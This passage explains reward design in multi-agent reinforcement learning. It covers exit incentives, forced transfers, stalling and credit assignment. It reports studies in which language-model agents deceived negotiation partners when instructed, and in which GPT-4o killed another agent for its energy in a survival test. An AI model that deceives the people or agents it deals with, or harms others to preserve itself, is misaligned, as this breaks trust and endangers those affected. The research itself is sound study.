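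Models can also form alliances without binding contracts. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game based on the board game *Risk*, in which four players fight over twelve territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players can negotiate in private and send troops to support each other, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. The models' instructions specified that only one player could win.

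O'Neill and colleagues changed the rules or instructions for one agent at a time and measured how often it won from 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Instruction to deal with only one partner | 16.7% |
| Instruction to negotiate more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Instruction to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Instruction to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

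The drop for a single partner could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the other differences are statistically significant. An agent that couldn't negotiate won only about half as often. This measures the disadvantage of being left out while the other three can still make deals. It doesn't mean that negotiation benefits the players as a group, since at most one of them can win.

Deception helped the agent in a similar way. The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21 to 83 percent, and the share of promises that the agent kept fell from 71 to 62 percent. The agent's opponents were other language models, which accepted about two thirds of their deals without a counteroffer. More suspicious players might have punished the deception. Without that instruction, the models kept most of their promises, whereas Hughes and colleagues' learners had to discover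 trust through their own rewards and failed to do so. The language models had learned how people make deals from human text and earlier training, which probably explains much of the difference, though the games are also very different.

### Rivalry between teams

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether competition between teams makes agents more cooperative. Six copies of a language model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The instructions called the moves "action_a" and "action_b", to avoid the associations of words like "cooperate". Again, the models only read about their goals and had no training on the game. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative:

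| Tournament | Qwen3 | Phi4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teams, everyone plays everyone | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Two teams, matches only between teams | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Two teams, everyone plays everyone | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Rivalry alone had no effect on Qwen3's cooperation and made Phi4 less cooperative. Both cooperated most when they also played against their own teammates, and most of the increase came from those matches. Cogito, by contrast, cooperated most when it met only the other team. It also did worst on questions about the game's rules and state, so Tonini and Galke suspect that it didn't fully understand the game.

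They take the results for Qwen3 and Phi4 as evidence that an outside rival encourages cooperation within a team. A simpler explanation is that the instructions in the last tournament made the highest group score a goal, as well as the highest personal score. With these payoffs, cooperating with a teammate always raises the group score. A shared team score would favor cooperation even without another team, but the study didn't include a tournament with a shared score and no rival team.

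The first tournament isn't a neutral baseline either. Its instructions gave each agent the goal of having "the highest personal score", which depends on rank. An agent trying to finish first has less reason to cooperate than one trying to score many points, because cooperating gives points to a rival.

The opening moves are harder to explain by the team score alone. Agents didn't know whom they were facing in the first round of a match, yet Qwen3's cooperation rate in these rounds rose from 27 percent in the first tournament to 39 percent in the last, and Phi4's rose from 29 to 43 percent. Two of an agent's five opponents in the last tournament were teammates, so cooperating with a stranger could help the team but was more likely to help the other side.

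## Taking points from rivals and how totals turn negative

A *forced transfer* moves points from one agent to another without the loser's consent, unlike a voluntary gift. The victim loses $t$ points. The taker gains those $t$ points but loses $c$ points for making the transfer, so its score changes by $t - c$.

Taking points is different from destroying a rival's points or getting to a token first. If A destroys three of B's points, B loses them and nobody gains any. If A picks up a token that B was walking toward, A gains a point and B misses out on one, but B keeps everything it already had.

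*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hunter-gatherer society of language-model agents, with separate rules for robbing, fighting and collecting plants. Agents have health points and die when they run out. An agent loses 1 health point whenever it tries to rob another, and if it succeeds, it gains the amount it tried to take. Fighting also uses 1 point and can injure the target, but the attacker gains no health. Collecting plants uses no health but leaves fewer plants for everyone else. A robber's chance of success depends on the two agents' strength and always lies between 10 and 90 percent. At 50 percent, a robber who tries to take 3 points gains 0.5 on average and the victim loses 1.5. The group's total therefore falls by 1, the point the robber used in the attempt.

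### The taking game

Suppose A and B each decide once, at the same moment, whether to take from the other. Taking always succeeds, with $t = 3$ and $c = 1$. Their scores are:

| | B doesn't take | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't take** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **A takes** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

When both agents take, the transfers cancel and each is left with the cost. Taking raises A's score by 2 whatever B does, from 0 to 2 if B doesn't take and from −3 to −1 if B does. The same is true for B, so agents that maximize their own reward both take, and each ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it would get if neither took.

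This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which refraining from taking counts as cooperating. In general, a lone taker gets $t - c$ and its victim gets $-t$, while each agent gets 0 if neither takes and $-c$ if both do. These payoffs are in the order a prisoner's dilemma requires whenever $t > c > 0$. If $c$ is larger than $t$, taking lowers the taker's own score. If $c$ is zero, both agents end up at 0 whether they both take or both refrain, so they have no shared loss to avoid.

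The dilemma doesn't depend on the scores being negative. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prisoner's dilemma remains one if the same constant is added to all its payoffs or they are all multiplied by the same positive number. Adding 3 to every score in the table gives payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, the usual values except that mutual defection gives each player 2 instead of 1.

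If the game repeats, two agents can deter each other with the policy "don't take until the other does, then take forever". A taker gains $t - c$ once and then loses $c$ in every later round, so restraint is an equilibrium when

$$\gamma \ge 1 - \frac{c}{t}$$

With $t = 3$ and $c = 1$, the discount factor $\gamma$ must be at least 2/3 for a threat to deter taking. Taking is harder to deter when $c$, the taker's own loss from each taking, is smaller. At $c = 0.3$, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.9, and at $c = 0$ no threat works, because an agent that always takes never loses anything overall.

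### Taking under three scoring rules

With a weight of $w$ on the other agent's score, taking changes the taker's reward by $(t - c) - wt$. The table shows this change for $t = 3$ at two different costs:

| Scoring rule | Change in the taker's reward | $c = 1$ | $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ($w = 1$) | $-c$ | −1 | −5 |
| Own reward ($w = 0$) | $t - c$ | +2 | −2 |
| Relative score ($w = -1$) | $2t - c$ | +5 | +1 |

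Under pooled rewards, taking points from a rival lowers the total by $c$, because the $t$ points taken stay in the pool. Under own reward, taking raises the taker's score when $t$ exceeds $c$. Relative scoring counts the transfer twice, as the taker's gain and as the rival's loss, so taking raises the taker's score whenever $2t$ exceeds $c$.

If an agent has to give up 5 points to take 3 from a rival, its own score falls by 2 and the rival's falls by 3. Under relative scoring, the agent still takes the points because its lead grows by 1. This is spite in the sense used earlier. The agent wouldn't give up 5 points to destroy the rival's 3 points instead of taking them, because its lead would shrink by 2.

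The rival has the same incentive, and if both take, each loses 5 points per round while their rewards stay at 0.

For values of $w$ between these three rules, taking increases an agent's reward only while $w$ is below $1 - c/t$, which is 2/3 when $c = 1$. This threshold is the same whether or not the other agent takes, so there is no middle range of $w$ in which one agent takes and the other holds back. The game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 does have such a range.

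Spiteful taking, like other attacks that lose the attacker points, is less rewarding in larger groups. Suppose each agent is scored against its rivals' average, and an agent loses $c$ points to take $t$ points from one of its $n - 1$ rivals. Its reward changes by $t - c + t/(n-1)$. With $t = 3$ and $c = 5$, the change is +1 with one rival and −0.5 with two. If $c$ is only 1, taking raises the reward by more than 2 in a group of any size, because the taker's own total rises by 2.

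### When scores fall below zero

Each forced transfer lowers the group's total score by $c$. If the agents start at zero, earn $Y$ points of new income between them and take $K$ times, their total is

$$Y - Kc$$

When taking is free, the agents' total score equals their new income, $Y$. An agent falls below zero only if it loses more points in transfers than it gains from transfers and new income, and other agents hold the points it lost. All the agents can be below zero only if their total is negative, which requires the costs of taking to exceed new income. Even then, an agent that takes successfully may gain points overall.

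For example, suppose A and B each find a one-point token every other step and take points from each other on every step. If the penalty for taking is 0.3 points, each gains an average of 0.2 points per step. If the penalty is 1 point, each loses an average of 0.5. The size of the transfers makes no difference here because they cancel.

These sums allow an agent to lose points it doesn't have. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation it can't, because a robber may only try to take health the victim still has. Health also has an upper limit, so a robber close to it wastes some of what it takes, and the group then loses more health than the robbery itself uses up.

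Negative rewards can also come from the scoring rule when no agent has taken points from another. If a rule subtracts the group's average from each score, the rewards add up to zero, so at least one agent has a negative reward whenever scores differ. For example, five agents who collect 10, 9, 5, 4 and 1 points average 5.8, so their rewards are 4.2, 3.2, −0.8, −1.8 and −4.8. Doubling every score would also double the negative rewards.

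A penalty for each step can also turn totals negative. In Altmann and colleagues' version of the apple game Harvest, each agent loses 0.01 points every step and can stun a rival for 25 steps. The stunning beam takes no points, and neither does the beam in Gathering, a similar game. But in a two-agent test, an agent that spent most of its time stunned averaged about −0.01 per step, while its aggressive rival averaged 0.9. When both were aggressive, they averaged 0.06 because they collected enough apples to offset the penalty.

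Both sides of a contest can average below zero if the penalty for losing is larger than the reward for winning. *Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, a personal programming project, gives the seeker 10 points for a catch and −10 if time runs out. The hider gets 6 points for surviving and −10 if caught. Ignoring the smaller rewards during play, the seeker must win more than half its games to average above zero, and the hider must survive more than 62.5 percent. If the seeker wins 45 percent, it averages −1 and the hider averages −1.2.

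### Taking a rival's coins

No published reinforcement learning experiment appears to give agents a plain "steal" action and report their average scores. The closest substitute is Coins, a two-player grid-world game with coins in each player's color. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's color, that player loses 2. The changes in score match a forced transfer with $t = 2$ and $c = 1$, although no points move between the players. Taking a rival's coin therefore changes the taker's reward by −1 under pooling, +1 under own reward and +3 under relative scoring.

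If both players ignore color, half the coins they pick up belong to the other player. Each coin then adds an average of $1 - 2/2 = 0$ points to their combined score. *JaxMARL* (2023), a collection of test environments, also gives the expected reward as 0. Altmann and colleagues calculate that if the players together pick up one coin per step, each averages 0.5 points per step when both take only their own coins and 0 when both also take each other's.

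Trained agents behave much as these incentives predict. In *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone. Their combined score stayed around zero throughout training, even as they collected more coins. Agents trained toward equal outcomes learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided the other player's coins, and their combined score rose markedly. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017) had already reported the same difference in which coins selfish and prosocial agents pick up.

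*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) estimates the highest possible combined score in its version of the game at about 50 points per 500-step episode, compared with zero for the selfish agents. Their total is zero rather than negative because the points they gain from coins exactly offset the penalties. With a penalty of 3 instead of 2, each coin collected would lower the combined score by half a point on average, and the agents would lose more as they got better at collecting coins.

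*D3C* (2020) let the agents' weights on each other's scores change during training. In one run, two agents that had learned to cooperate gave more weight to their own scores and took more of each other's coins, then returned to cooperating. A single run isn't much evidence, but it is consistent with the threshold of $w = 1/2$ for Coins.

Retaliation can also make taking less attractive. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) tests agents in Coins with preprogrammed partners. One of these partners leaves the agent's coins alone until the agent takes one of the partner's, and then collects coins of either color for the next 100 steps. If the episode lasts long enough, a selfish agent that has learned to take every coin will do worse with this partner than one that has learned to leave the partner's coins alone.

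For some of its experiments with human players, *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* removed the negative scores from Coins by adding 2 to every outcome. Picking up any coin then earned 3 points, and the other player received 2 if the coin was the collector's color and 0 if it wasn't. The paper argues that this preserves the dilemma because every outcome rises by the same amount. That is true if somebody picks up every coin anyway. But the extra points come with each coin, not with each step, so they also make it worse to leave a coin on the floor:

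| What happens to B's coin | Combined score, original rules | Combined score, adjusted rules |
|---|---|---|
| B picks it up | +1 | +5 |
| Nobody picks it up | 0 | 0 |
| A picks it up | −1 | +3 |

To get a high combined score, A should always leave B's coin under the original rules, but under the adjusted rules it should take the coin if B is unlikely to reach it.

### Predator-prey tag

In the Farama Foundation's *Simple Tag*, a standard predator-prey test environment, the prey receives −10 and predators receive +10 for each collision between them, according to the documentation. By default, three predators chase one prey for 25 steps around two obstacles. The prey has a top speed of 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the predators.

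This looks like a costless transfer of 10 points, but it isn't one with the default settings. According to Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag*, every predator receives 10 points when any of them touches the prey. One touch therefore costs the prey 10 and earns the three predators 30 between them, which raises the total by 20. In general, with $m$ predators, a touch changes the total by

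$$10(m - 1)$$

The rewards for a touch add up to zero only when there is a single predator. The program also checks for contact on every step, so a predator that stays in contact for three steps collects the reward three times. The average reward over all four agents goes up as the prey gets caught more often.

The prey has no way of earning points, so its best possible score is 0. It could easily keep this score by running away in a straight line, which is why the environment also penalizes it for leaving the area. The penalty depends on the prey's distance from the center along each axis:

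| Distance along one axis | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 2.2 or more | 10 |

The penalties for the two axes add up, so a prey far outside the area on both axes loses 20 points per step. Predators receive no penalty for leaving the area. No agent receives the points that the prey loses this way, so in a game with one predator the total can only be zero or negative.

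The prey can still improve its score by briefly going over the edge. At a distance of 1.2, it loses about 1.5 points per step, compared with 10 for a single touch. If it can avoid all contact there, it loses fewer points by going outside whenever it would otherwise be touched on more than about 15 percent of steps. The prey can't escape a bad position by ending the game early, because a default episode always runs for 25 steps.

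### Killing and robbery in survival games

Agents may kill rivals even when they lose points for doing so. In a survival game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), eating food earned 5 points and killing another agent brought a small penalty. When there were 225 agents, they gathered food and left each other alone. When there were 630, agents near the food rushed toward it, while those farther away formed groups and attacked others. The attackers took no points from their victims, but fewer rivals meant more food for the survivors.

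By contrast, *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) found that agents in its most competitive two-player version killed each other in very few episodes, even after 10 million training steps. An agent earned only 1 point for each step it stayed alive, whereas a kill transferred 100 points from the victim to the killer and ended the episode.

Fanti's explanation is that surviving could bring much more reward than killing. This is true of the undiscounted points in a long episode, but the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a point per step worth at most 100 in total. A guaranteed kill would therefore be worth at least as much as surviving peacefully. The risk of losing the fight probably matters more. A fight to the death between evenly matched agents has an average reward of about 0, while staying apart can be worth up to 100. The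 agents in this version also moved erratically and often failed to collect healing items, so they may not have learned to fight well.

Agents can also learn to take from others without having a specific action for it. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), four agents foraged for two kinds of food and could trade by leaving food for each other. In one of five trials, an agent without a trading partner interfered whenever two others tried to trade. It then left them alone and collected food they offered. The paper compares this to tolerated theft, in which an owner gives up food because defending it would be worse than losing it.

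The experiments with language models report how often agents attacked or survived, not their average scores. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2. An agent could kill the other and take its energy. Without food, their combined energy could only fall, so taking the other's energy could prolong one agent's life but could not save both.

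Masumori and Ikegami didn't tell the agents to survive, but GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models did in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83 percent of trials. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent when the instructions described the situation as a game. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so the differences between models are very uncertain. Because one change in wording had such a large effect, it is also hard to say how strongly the models were inclined to take from others.

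Zhou and colleagues gave their agents explicit moral types. Each run started with two agents of each type, and the table shows how many of the 20 runs still had members of that type after 80 steps:

| Moral type | Allowed to harm others | Runs survived |
|---|---|---|
| Universal: helps everyone | No | 12 |
| Reciprocal: helps those who do the same | Yes | 10 |
| Kin-focused: helps only relatives | Yes | 8 |
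| Selfish: helps nobody | Yes | 4 |

The selfish agents did worst, but robbery may not have been the reason, since they also didn't feed their children and had trouble finding hunting partners. The kin-focused agents were also allowed to rob outsiders, yet they survived in six of eight runs, more than any other type, when food was plentiful and everyone could see each other's type. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes killed each other because they saw each other as competitors and expected no help.

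## When ending the episode beats playing on

An agent that keeps losing points may do better to stop playing. Suppose it expects to lose 1 point on every step it stays in the game. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses add up to $-1/(1-0.95) = -20$. If dying ends the episode with a single penalty of 10, the agent gets a higher return by dying than by playing on.

The −20 is the agent's *continuation value*, the total discounted reward it expects if it goes on playing. Call it $V$, and let $E$ be the value of leaving, including any penalty and any reward that still reaches the agent afterwards. The agent has an *exit incentive* when

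$$E > V$$

An agent that loses $\ell$ points per step and takes a penalty of $D$ for leaving should quit when $D < \ell/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent in the example is indifferent because its future losses are worth −10, the same as the penalty. At 0.99 they are worth −100. An agent that gives more weight to the future should therefore be more willing to quit a losing game.

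Whether to quit also depends on the time left. With $n$ steps to go, the losses add up to $\ell(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. At a discount factor of 0.95, the total is 9.7 points with 13 steps left and 10.2 with 14. The agent should therefore keep playing a losing game if 13 or fewer steps remain and quit if more remain.

Researchers call agents with an exit incentive "suicidal", a term that describes their behavior and doesn't imply feelings. Even a Q-learning agent that is just a table of numbers is suicidal in this sense if the action that ends its game has the highest number.

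### Two theorems about death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked out when an ideal agent would seek or avoid death. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general learner that no computer could run, and a variant that already knows how its environment works. Death means the agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. In these models, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies on this step.

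A dead agent adds nothing more to its return. Martin and colleagues prove that death therefore has the same value as an endless state with a reward of 0 (their Theorem 5), even if nobody ever chose that number. Two results follow for the agent that knows its environment:

- If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death (Theorem 7).
- If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

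The proofs compare the other options with certain death, which is worth 0. With negative rewards, every other option is worth less than 0, so death is the best one. With non-negative rewards, no option is worth less than 0, and Martin and colleagues assume that at least one is worth more than 0, so death can't be the best.

Neither theorem covers rewards of mixed sign. In that case, whether ending the episode is better than playing on depends on the sign of the continuation value, which is the exit condition with $E = 0$. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently. The main difference is probably that a trained agent only approximates the best policy, so it may never discover a beneficial exit.

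An agent that doesn't know its environment can also underestimate its risk of dying. Every step it survives is evidence that the world is safe, and it can't learn from the only contrary evidence, its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, along the path it actually follows, shrinks to zero even in a dangerous world. Agents trained in episodes mostly avoid this problem because the algorithm learns from each death and restarts them.

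Martin and colleagues also suggest using an exit incentive as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and point out that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk. The proposal also depends on the agent never finding a way to hold its reward at 0 while alive, because an agent that could do this would have no reason to die.

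### Why adding a constant changes the best policy

Adding the same number to every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma leaves the dilemma as it was. In a game that agents can leave early, the same change can reverse the best policy. A constant $c$ added to every step's reward adds

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

to a game of $n$ steps. If all games have the same length, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stays put. If lengths vary, a positive constant favors long games and a negative one favors short games.

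Suppose an agent can walk out of a maze in 5 steps or wander around for 50, with a discount factor of 0.95. At −1 per step, walking out is worth −4.5 and wandering −18.5. Add 2 to every reward, and they are worth 4.5 and 18.5, so the agent should wander. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same reversal, in which any positive reward per step makes the best policy avoid the goal. Doubling every reward would not cause this, because the value after the episode ends would still be 0 and all other values would keep their signs.

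Martin and colleagues explain their two theorems by pointing out that death has an implicit reward of 0, which stays the same when a designer shifts the other rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. The shift therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

When an algorithm learns the reward, the constant can be wrong without anyone noticing. Some methods infer the reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behavior. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that adding a constant to the reward changes none of the predicted choices, so the choices can't reveal whether a step should be worth −1 or +1. In imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy demonstrations, many implementations mistakenly give ended episodes a value of zero, so the sign of the learned reward determines whether the agent hurries to end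 the episode or puts it off. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these tendencies termination bias and survival bias.

*DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for biases toward ending or prolonging an episode. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased toward ending the episode does well when rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1. A biased algorithm can therefore look skilled on any task that its bias happens to suit.

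An agent can have an incentive to end an episode early even when it has no rival. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a program had to balance a simulated pendulum while penalties accumulated, and the episode ended early if the pendulum strayed too far. This created a false optimum in which the program drove the pendulum out of bounds to avoid further penalties. The paper warns that earlier work had given too little attention to the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards.

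### Who should leave a competitive game

Under zero-sum scoring, the agents' continuation values also add up to zero, provided they share a discount factor. With two agents, if A's value is −8, B's is 8. If leaving is worth 0, A has an incentive to leave and B has an incentive to keep A in the game. In a group of five, up to four agents can have negative continuation values, but never all five.

In a zero-sum game, the agents' true values add up to zero, but their learned estimates may not. In Pong they didn't, because both networks predicted that they would win. If both agents instead predicted a loss, they could both quit an even game.

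Being able to leave also protects the loser. If A can leave for a penalty of $D$, it never has to lose more than $D$. In a two-player game that stays zero-sum when A leaves, B can't win more than $D$ either.

Forced transfers can give every agent an incentive to exit if agents lose points by making them. Suppose A and B take from each other on every step, each losing 1 point per step by doing so, and have no other income. Under own reward, each has a continuation value of −20, so each would do better to exit with any penalty below 20 than to continue forever.

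If one agent leaves, the taking of points stops and the other no longer has a reason to leave, so each would rather the other left first. With an exit penalty of 10, in one equilibrium each agent leaves with a probability of only about 5 percent per step, and both lose points while they wait.

Under relative scoring, when both agents take from each other, neither has a reason to leave, because their losses cancel and both rewards stay at 0. A weight of −0.5 on others gives an intermediate result, in which each agent's reward is −0.5 per step and its continuation value is −10.

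These results assume that an agent's score stops changing once it leaves. If the scoring rule kept counting the other agents' points, an agent that had left would still receive $w$ times whatever they earned later, which is a loss under relative scoring.

Whether this removes the exit incentive depends on how the rival was getting ahead. In the table, A is losing to B under relative scoring, with a discount factor of 0.95 and no exit penalty. In the first row, B collects more tokens than A (0.75 per step against 0.25). In the second, B gives up 1 point on every step to take 3 from A. If A leaves, B collects one token per step in both cases.

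| | A plays on | A leaves, counting stops | A leaves, counting continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| B collects more tokens | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| B takes A's points | −100 | 0 | −20 |

Continued counting keeps A playing in the first game, because B would gain even more if A left, but not in the second, where B's gains depend on A staying. So it removes the incentive to exit only if the rival would pull ahead at least as fast without the agent.

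No published experiment appears to combine forced transfers with a way to quit. The link between the two is derived from the exit condition, and trained agents may not behave as it predicts. The nearest evidence comes from Fanti's survival game, in which agents earned 1 point for each step they stayed alive. In one two-player version, the episode ran until both agents were dead, and agents attacked whenever an opponent came within range. In another, the episode ended at the first death, and each step spent dead brought −1. Agents in that version learned to hold back their attacks when an opponent was in range, and kills almost vanished.

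The ending rule is a likely reason, because in the second version a kill also stopped the killer from earning points, which it had been doing at one per step. Fanti's agents therefore seem to have responded to the value of continuing, but none of them was in a position where ending the episode would have scored more than playing on.

### Stalling

Many games penalize only defeat, with no losses along the way. Quitting usually counts as defeat in these games, so a losing agent gains nothing by quitting, but it does gain by delaying. With a discount factor of 0.95, a defeat that scores −1 is worth −0.60 if it comes 10 steps from now and −0.08 if it comes 50 steps from now. The loser should run away and the winner should chase, since the winner's +1 shrinks at the same rate.

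Stalling becomes more attractive when reaching the time limit counts as a draw. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of winning a fight and otherwise loses, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Fighting earns −0.4 points on average, while stalling until the time limit earns 0. The Pong agents that Tampuu and colleagues trained without a reward for scoring did something similar when they stopped serving.

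Designers can stop a draw from being a safe outcome. *TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a simulator of team battles that gives agents +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The paper reports that the −1 often makes agents avoid combat. To counter this, the team with the better average health wins when time runs out, and an exact tie counts as a defeat for the team being trained. The paper doesn't report how agents behave without this rule, so the rule's effect is hard to judge.

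Counting a draw as a defeat seems to work only partly. In the 30 percent example, with 50 steps left, an agent under this rule gets −0.08 by never fighting, −0.40 by fighting at once and −0.03 by fighting at the last moment. The rule therefore gives it a reason to fight, but only at the last moment. TABX also rewards agents on every step for any improvement in their side's health relative to the enemy's, which gives a team that can win exchanges a reason to start fighting earlier.

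### Accidental deaths in Pommerman

Researchers also use "suicide" for deaths that no reward encourages. In Pommerman, a test environment based on the video game Bomberman, four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board and use bombs to clear a path and kill their opponents. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it, and the flames kill any agent they reach, including the one that placed the bomb.

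Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* how often an agent moving at random would die from its own bomb. On a typical starting board, the risk in the four corners was 38, 38, 39 and 46 percent. On an empty board it was 16 percent. In one narrow corridor, only one of the $5^9$ (about two million) possible move sequences led to safety. An agent may need eight bombs to reach an opponent, and at a 40 percent risk per bomb it would survive all eight less than 2 percent of the time.

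These deaths bring a reward of −1, the worst result in the game, so the agents have no exit incentive. They die because they haven't yet learned to get out of the way. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) note in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* that agents commonly learn to stop placing bombs altogether. That keeps them alive, but they can't clear a path or attack.

Safer exploration solves much of this. Gao and Kartal's team wrote a filter that removes moves leading to certain death, and trained agents against opponents that never moved. Without the filter, the agents had won no games after 5,000 rounds of training, which took five days. With it, they learned to win, and later won about 40 percent of free-for-all games against three copies of the standard scripted opponent, compared with the 25 percent or so expected of an equally strong player.

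Kartal and colleagues used a planner instead of a filter. On a smaller board with two players, one of 24 parallel training processes chose its moves by simulating possible futures, and the network learned to imitate those moves. It learned faster than a network trained without the planner. The network learned better from a planner that ran 75 simulations per move than from one that ran 150, perhaps because the planner with fewer simulations produced more examples in the same time.

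More training should therefore make accidental deaths rarer, but an agent with an incentive to end the episode should learn to die more reliably. A death rate measured early in training isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Sacrifice and posthumous credit

Under a shared reward, an agent's exit value $E$ includes whatever its teammates go on to earn. If an agent dies so that its team can collect 1 point 50 steps later, its death is worth 0.61 at a discount factor of 0.99. An ordinary learning algorithm would value it at 0, because the agent's record stops at its death, before the point arrives.

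Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this *posthumous credit assignment*. The usual solution is an *absorbing state*, which an agent enters when it dies and can't leave until the whole team has finished. The agent takes no meaningful actions there but still receives the team's rewards, so the algorithm can trace them back to what the agent did before it died.

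Absorbing states act as placeholders for dead agents, and they take up memory and communication. If more than half of a team dies, the computer uses more of both on dead agents than on living ones. The placeholders also make learning harder. Cohen and colleagues had a neural network learn to average up to ten numbers, with a placeholder wherever a number was missing. The more placeholders there could be, the more examples the network needed.

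Their alternative, MA-POCA, builds on COMA, which compares each agent's action with the others that agent could have taken. COMA's critic has a fixed number of inputs, so it needs a placeholder for each dead agent. MA-POCA's critic uses attention, which can handle any number of inputs, and takes input only from the agents still alive. From this input, it learns to predict the team's future reward, including reward that arrives after a teammate's death.

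Cohen and colleagues tested both on Dungeon Escape. Five agents are locked in with a dragon that carries a key. An agent can kill the dragon by running into it, but this removes the agent from the game as well. A teammate can then pick up the key and open the door, which earns the team 1 point. They also trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that had no way of passing on rewards from after an agent's death:

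- The PPO agents learned to use the key when they saw it, but not how to get it. They escaped about half the time, after running into the dragon by accident, and their results got worse as they learned to avoid it.
- COMA with absorbing states eventually found the best policy, but slowly.
- MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA and varied less between its ten training runs.

The PPO agents show the reverse of an exit incentive, because more training made them less likely to die even though dying was the right move for the team. MA-POCA's treatment of death doesn't entirely explain its lead over COMA, since MA-POCA also learned slightly faster in two tasks where no agents died. Its lead was large, though, in the two tasks where agents could die or join midway.

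Giving dead agents their team's later rewards can also reinforce pointless deaths. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the team version of Pommerman, in which one agent kills an opponent and then blows itself up, and its teammate kills the remaining opponent. Both receive the reward for winning, so the update makes the first agent's fatal mistake more likely. With enough games the error should average out, because careless deaths also lose games. Until then, the same noise that reinforces idle agents also reinforces these deaths.

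Their agents, which came second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition, trained with a more detailed reward. An agent lost 0.5 when its teammate died, and an agent that was dead when its team won received 0.5. If a surviving winner receives 1 and a loser −1, an agent still benefits from sacrificing itself, but only when this greatly improves its team's chance of winning. Ignoring draws and the smaller rewards, an agent whose team has a 50 percent chance of winning should sacrifice itself only if doing so raises that chance above 67 percent.

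Careless deaths may persist because they don't directly lower the team's reward. When Fanti put agents into teams of two with a shared reward, one member of each team often died early by standing outside the safe zone, while its teammate survived much longer. The reward depended on whether anyone on the team was alive, so the first death didn't lower it directly. Fanti suspects that the agents had also learned to stay away from each other to avoid attacks, even if that meant leaving the safe zone.

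### Repairs and their side effects

A designer who wants losing agents to keep playing can increase the penalty for dying, improve the rewards for staying alive, or keep applying the per-step losses after an agent dies. The table shows each change applied to an agent that loses 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.95 and a death penalty of 10.

| Repair | Playing on | Dying | Side effect |
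|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | −10 | |
| Raise the death penalty to 25 | −20 | −25 | Agents avoid useful risks |
| Add 1 to the reward for each step alive | 0 | −10 | Agents prolong games they could finish |
| Keep charging 1 per step after death | −20 | −29 | Dead agents use up training time |

The *terminal penalty* has to exceed the worst losses an agent can expect, but a much larger one makes agents too cautious. If placing a bomb carries a 40 percent risk of death, that risk lowers the expected score of the agent in the table by $0.4 \times (25-20) = 2$ points when the penalty is 25, and by 32 points when it is 100. The penalty also discourages sacrifices that would help a team, and it encourages stalling in games without running losses.

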